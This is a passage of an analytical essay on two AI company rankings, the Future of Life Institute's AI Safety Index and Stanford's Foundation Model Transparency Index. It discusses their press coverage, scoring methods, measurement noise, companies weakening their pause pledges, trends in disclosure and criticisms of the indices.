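The news agency AFP led with the ranking. The English version of its story, eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, opens with Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to combat "existential" threats, then immediately reports Meta's two-place rise and xAI's three-place fall. It mentions the seven researchers and governance experts who served as outside reviewers. La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026), a Spanish version in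 a Paraguayan newspaper, leaves out both the changes in rank and the reviewers, so a reader would conclude that the institute had graded the companies itself. The article lists the six domains and the sources of evidence but doesn't mention the institute's campaigning or any uncertainty in the scores.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led instead with the companies' weakened commitments and gave their ranks further down. It explained the method and named the companies that had skipped the survey. It also noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its concerns.

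A panel whose members hold similar views is more likely to affect the level of the grades than the order of the companies. Less worried experts might have given Anthropic a B and Meta a C without changing which was ahead. They might also have given less weight to Existential Safety, where the top grade was a D+, which would have raised most of the scores. The finding that no company scored above a C+ therefore depends more on the choice of panel than the finding that Anthropic came first does.

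NPR stations ran a short item from the programme *Here & Now*. The headline and summary of Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) give no ranks or grades, and the summary attributes the finding to "a new third-party review" without naming the institute. WFAE's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) carried the same wording in North Carolina. Axios and the NPR stations chose the more reliable story, because anyone can check whether a company has removed a promise from a published policy, whereas a change of two or three places in the ranking may come from hundredths of a point.

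### Effects on the companies

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them took part, compared with little or no interest at first. Participation has grown over the life of the index, but it has stopped growing. Five of eight companies answered for the winter edition and five of nine for the summer one. xAI stopped answering, so at least one other company must have started. No company has publicly confirmed that the index changed a decision.

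Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all released new or fuller safety frameworks since the winter edition. The institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU, which are a better explanation than the index's grades because the laws carry fines. The index may still have influenced what the frameworks contain, because policy teams can use its indicators as a checklist.

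On its web page, the Future of Life Institute also presents its recommendations as ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would clearly make a company safer, such as the recommendation that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety group. The advice to Mistral to "improve weak safety benchmark performance" is riskier, because a company can do that by gaming the tests.

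Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The criticism is fair for one indicator, which grades companies on whether they prevent customers from training the safeguards out of their models. No company that releases its weights can fully do that. But the indicator is one of nine in its domain. Under equal weighting, going from an F to an A on it would raise Mistral's overall score by about 0.07, to 0.40, still below DeepSeek's 0.47. Mistral also got an F for risk assessment, for its safety framework and for governance, and a company can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not its models are open. Z.ai, which releases the weights of its best model, ranked fifth, two places above xAI, which keeps its best model closed.

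### The retreat from pause pledges

The clearest test of the index's influence is whether the leading companies kept their most important promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some commitment to pause if their models became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, told Krishan (2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*) that Anthropic had once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, but under its latest policy will consider pausing only if competitors do the same. She said OpenAI added similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their commitments entirely.

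These four companies also rank highest in the index, partly because only companies that have made a pledge can abandon one. Their argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Tegmark himself told Krishan that laboratories feel trapped and would lose out to competitors if they stopped, and he concludes that only binding rules for everyone can work. The panel still wants each company to commit to pausing regardless of what the others do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a coordinated pause, but only if the other major developers stopped too, under terms that everyone could verify. None of them defined what would trigger the pause.

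The reviewers strongly criticised the retreat, and one wrote that Anthropic's had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The grades barely reflect this criticism. Between the winter and summer editions, Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- and Meta's from a D+ to a C-. OpenAI's stayed at a C+, and only Google's fell, from a C+ to a C. Anthropic's framework had other strengths, including detailed risk tiers and a commitment to outside audits, and the reviewers could give these more weight. But a company that looked only at its grade would see no penalty for giving up the promise.

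The averaging makes a penalty even less likely to show. If the reviewers had cut Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade to a D, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.3 points and it would still have ranked first. This is a result of the weighting, not noise, because the lost pledge is one consideration within one indicator, in a domain that counts for a sixth of the score.

Ranking first is also weak evidence that a company is safe enough. On 18 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's stock market launch, the Center for AI Safety joined a coalition disputing the company's safety branding. It announced the coalition's statement under the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Six months earlier, Anthropic had the best average of the eight companies with results on the Center's own dashboard.

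## Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a group led from Stanford University, scores AI developers on how much they tell the public. Its scores depend much less on judgement than grades in the AI Safety Index, which rely heavily on the judgement of seven reviewers. The group has published three editions since October 2023, which makes the index the best available record of how companies behave when ranked repeatedly.

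### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Each edition has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. The indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself (including its abilities, risks and safeguards) and what happens after release. One indicator in the first edition was whether the developer disclosed the wages of the people who label its training data. The researchers score each company on a single flagship model.

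Two researchers score every indicator separately and settle their disagreements by discussion. They then send the scores to the company, which can contest them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) reports that eight of the ten companies in the first edition contested their scores.

In the third edition the two scorers disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, or 10.6 per company, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. If they had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, the standard error of a company's score would be

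SE = √(10.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 points.

Two companies' scores would then have to differ by about 4.5 points, or 4.5% of the scale, for the difference to be significant. Discussion should settle disagreements more accurately than a coin flip, so the true figure for disagreement alone is probably lower. The rough estimate for the AI Safety Index was about 8% of its scale. Yes-or-no scores are also easier to correct than a reviewer's overall impression, because the Stanford group publishes its evidence and reason for each score, and a company can point to a document the researchers overlooked.

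In 2025 the researchers had an AI agent repeat their document search for six companies, and it found relevant information they had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, though not all of it earned a point. The companies' replies then raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. Some of the increase came from corrections and some from new disclosures, but either way a company that ignores the researchers' emails can expect a lower score. The error from missed information is several times larger than the scorers' disagreements, and it mostly lowers scores.

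### Why the average rose and fell

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Who gathered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta (54) | Amazon (12) | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Hugging Face, ServiceNow and BigCode (85) | Adept (33) | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM (95) | xAI and Midjourney (14) | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

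The second edition used the same indicators as the first but asked companies to write their own reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) attributes 14.2 points of the new average to information that had not been public before. Some of the remaining 7 or so points of the 21-point rise probably came from documents that existed in 2023 but that the researchers had not found, and some from changes in which companies were assessed.

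The 17-point fall in the third edition is more misleading. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points come from changes in which companies were scored. Five developers averaging about 63 dropped out, and four averaging about 22 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) joined.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
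|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

The researchers rewrote most of the test, so even the 6-point fall isn't a clean measure. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had trained for in the later stages of development. Others became easier, such as those that now require companies to disclose their five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports on the new indicators, so a drop of 2 points at Amazon or 6 at Google is weak evidence that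 either company became more secretive.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, compared with 25 for the rest. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in transparency, because the companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators that anyone can check from public material. Anthropic left the initial report to the researchers and still scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which had all written their own, although it discussed its scores with the researchers at length.

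Meta's 29-point fall is too large for scoring noise to explain, and Meta wrote its own report in both years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, which is consistent with the fall. Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret, because the company stopped writing its own report and the researchers scored a closed model instead of an open one.

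### What companies disclosed, and what they took back

Companies gave the researchers 233 pieces of new information for the 2024 edition. Six disclosed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their models, and four disclosed how much energy they had used. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, which had been on sale since before the first edition. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, disclosed that all its data workers were in Germany and employed directly by the company.

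These disclosures vary in value. In its only new one, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect text by GPT-4. Its score rose by one point. Several companies gained points on data labour by stating that they used no outside workers. Excluding those companies lowers the average score for that topic from 50% to 36%.

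A point also does not mean that the information is right. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported training on 1,024 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours. Running that many chips for that long would total 1.8 million chip-hours, so either the chips were idle half the time or one of the figures is wrong. The index rewards companies for publishing such numbers, which in this case let outsiders notice the discrepancy.

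By 2025 some companies had stopped disclosing information they had given in 2024. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data and the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but disclosed none of these for its next flagship. OpenAI had named Microsoft as its computing provider but no longer named one. Meta still named the type of chip it used but not how many. These examples are better evidence of reduced disclosure than the total scores, because they compare the same companies' answers to much the same questions.

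Wan and colleagues link the retreat to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. The reasons companies gave mostly fit this explanation. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that disclosing computing figures would help competitors, and perhaps attackers, work out how it builds its models. Developers also have reason to fear lawsuits, and a slightly higher score on an academic index is little incentive to take that risk. A developer that lists its training data may give copyright holders evidence against it, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

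In other cases companies didn't have the information or found it expensive to collect. Large companies told the researchers in 2024 that they needed lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree before they could publish anything. Low scores can reflect different problems, since one company may never have measured its energy use while another has measured it and refuses to publish the figure.

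### Whether being ranked made the difference

The 2024 edition allows a rough test of whether the first ranking shamed companies into opening up. If it had, the eight developers ranked in both editions should have outscored the six newcomers in 2024. They did, but by only about one point on average. The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers could read the published indicators beforehand, and a larger share of them released their models openly (three of six, compared with three of eight), which tends to go with higher scores. Even so, being asked to fill in a report seems to have mattered more than having been ranked six months earlier.

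Customers may matter more than either. Some developers told the researchers they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. In 2025 the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 29 for the other nine. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its legal risk, so it has reasons to ask what went into it. IBM also advertises its models as trustworthy, so a score of 95 is useful to its sales staff in a way it wouldn't be to Meta's.

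Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, which leads Wan and colleagues to suggest that the largest American developers try to avoid very low ranks but see no benefit in a high one. This is plausible for some of them but fits Meta poorly, because a company trying to avoid a low rank would be unlikely to let its score halve.

The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 points in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Allowing for the changes in method, the index probably increased disclosure in 2024, and part of that increase lasted. Noise explains little of the change, because the large movements are many times the scoring error. The evidence that companies also changed how they build or release models is much weaker. AI21 Labs gained 50 points in 2024 for a model it had already trained, so better training or testing during development cannot explain the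 gain. Some companies did make a modest change in practice by setting up internal processes for reporting.

An audit can lead companies to improve their products. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2017 study of face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. When researchers repeated the audit a year later, the three companies had greatly narrowed those gaps, while Amazon and Kairos, audited for the first time, had gaps as large as the original ones. Because that audit measured how well the products worked, companies could improve their results only by improving the products, whereas they can usually gain a point in the transparency index by publishing a paragraph.

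### Objections

Open-source developers attacked the index soon after its first edition. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and Biderman (2023) argued that it measured how well a company had documented a commercial product rather than transparency. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI also published the critique. Lambert defined transparency as "openness in good faith" and thought the index's definition suited technology companies.

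The 2023 scores give this objection some support. Meta's Llama 2 came first with 54 points, one more than BLOOMZ, a model from an open research collaboration that had released its training data as well as its weights. BLOOMZ scored well ahead on data, labour and methods but got no points for disclosure of risks or safeguards, where Llama 2 did fairly well. A one-point gap is too small to rank one above the other, and whether Llama 2 deserved to score about as high as BLOOMZ depends on whether the reader wants to rebuild the model or use it safely.

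The Stanford group distinguishes openness from transparency and considers a company transparent if it explains what it does, whether or not it releases its model's weights. The distinction is useful because a buyer who can download a model may still know little about its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release their weights, yet scored 32, 31 and 26 in 2025. Open developers averaged 50 points that year and closed ones 35, but the open average would be 39 without IBM. The third edition also moved closer to the critics' idea of transparency by giving points for reproducible tests only when a company publishes its code and prompts.

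Equal weighting is a more serious problem for anyone interested in safety. Twelve of the 2025 indicators concern how a company acquired its data, while only ten concern the model's risks and the safeguards built into it. On those ten alone, OpenAI would rise from seventh place to joint second with Anthropic, behind IBM, and Writer would fall from second to sixth. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) suggests asking who will use a disclosure and for what decision. A copyright lawyer and an official worried about biological weapons would want different weights, and each can apply their own to the published answers for each indicator.

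Companies can also have very different amounts to disclose. IBM earned its near-perfect score with an 8-billion-parameter model that it said cost $10 million in total. Such a model is much less dangerous than the most advanced ones, and its training methods are less valuable to competitors. In 2024 each company chose which model to enter, and the researchers acknowledged that a company could pick its most transparent one. They also accept that transparency isn't the same as responsibility and that companies can use transparency to distract from bad conduct.

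Still, some of the indicators matter directly for safety. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results on release. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked, and none gave outsiders enough detail to repeat those tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers had no good way to tell how much of a benchmark score came from memorization.

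The researchers disclose possible conflicts of interest. Their centres at Stanford have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM came first in 2025. Since the evidence for each point is public, a sceptic can check IBM's answers one by one, which isn't possible with a confidential grade.

### Use in policy

Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the first edition for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. This is the researchers' own account of their influence, but the index had at least one direct link to European policy, because Rishi Bommasani, who leads it, was one of the 13 experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice. In these cases lawmakers used the list of questions, so errors of a few points in the companies' scores would have made no difference.

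EU regulation now influences the index in turn. The researchers matched their 2025 data indicators to the EU's template for the training data summaries that developers must publish. If scores on those indicators rise in the next edition, the law will be a more likely cause than the ranking.
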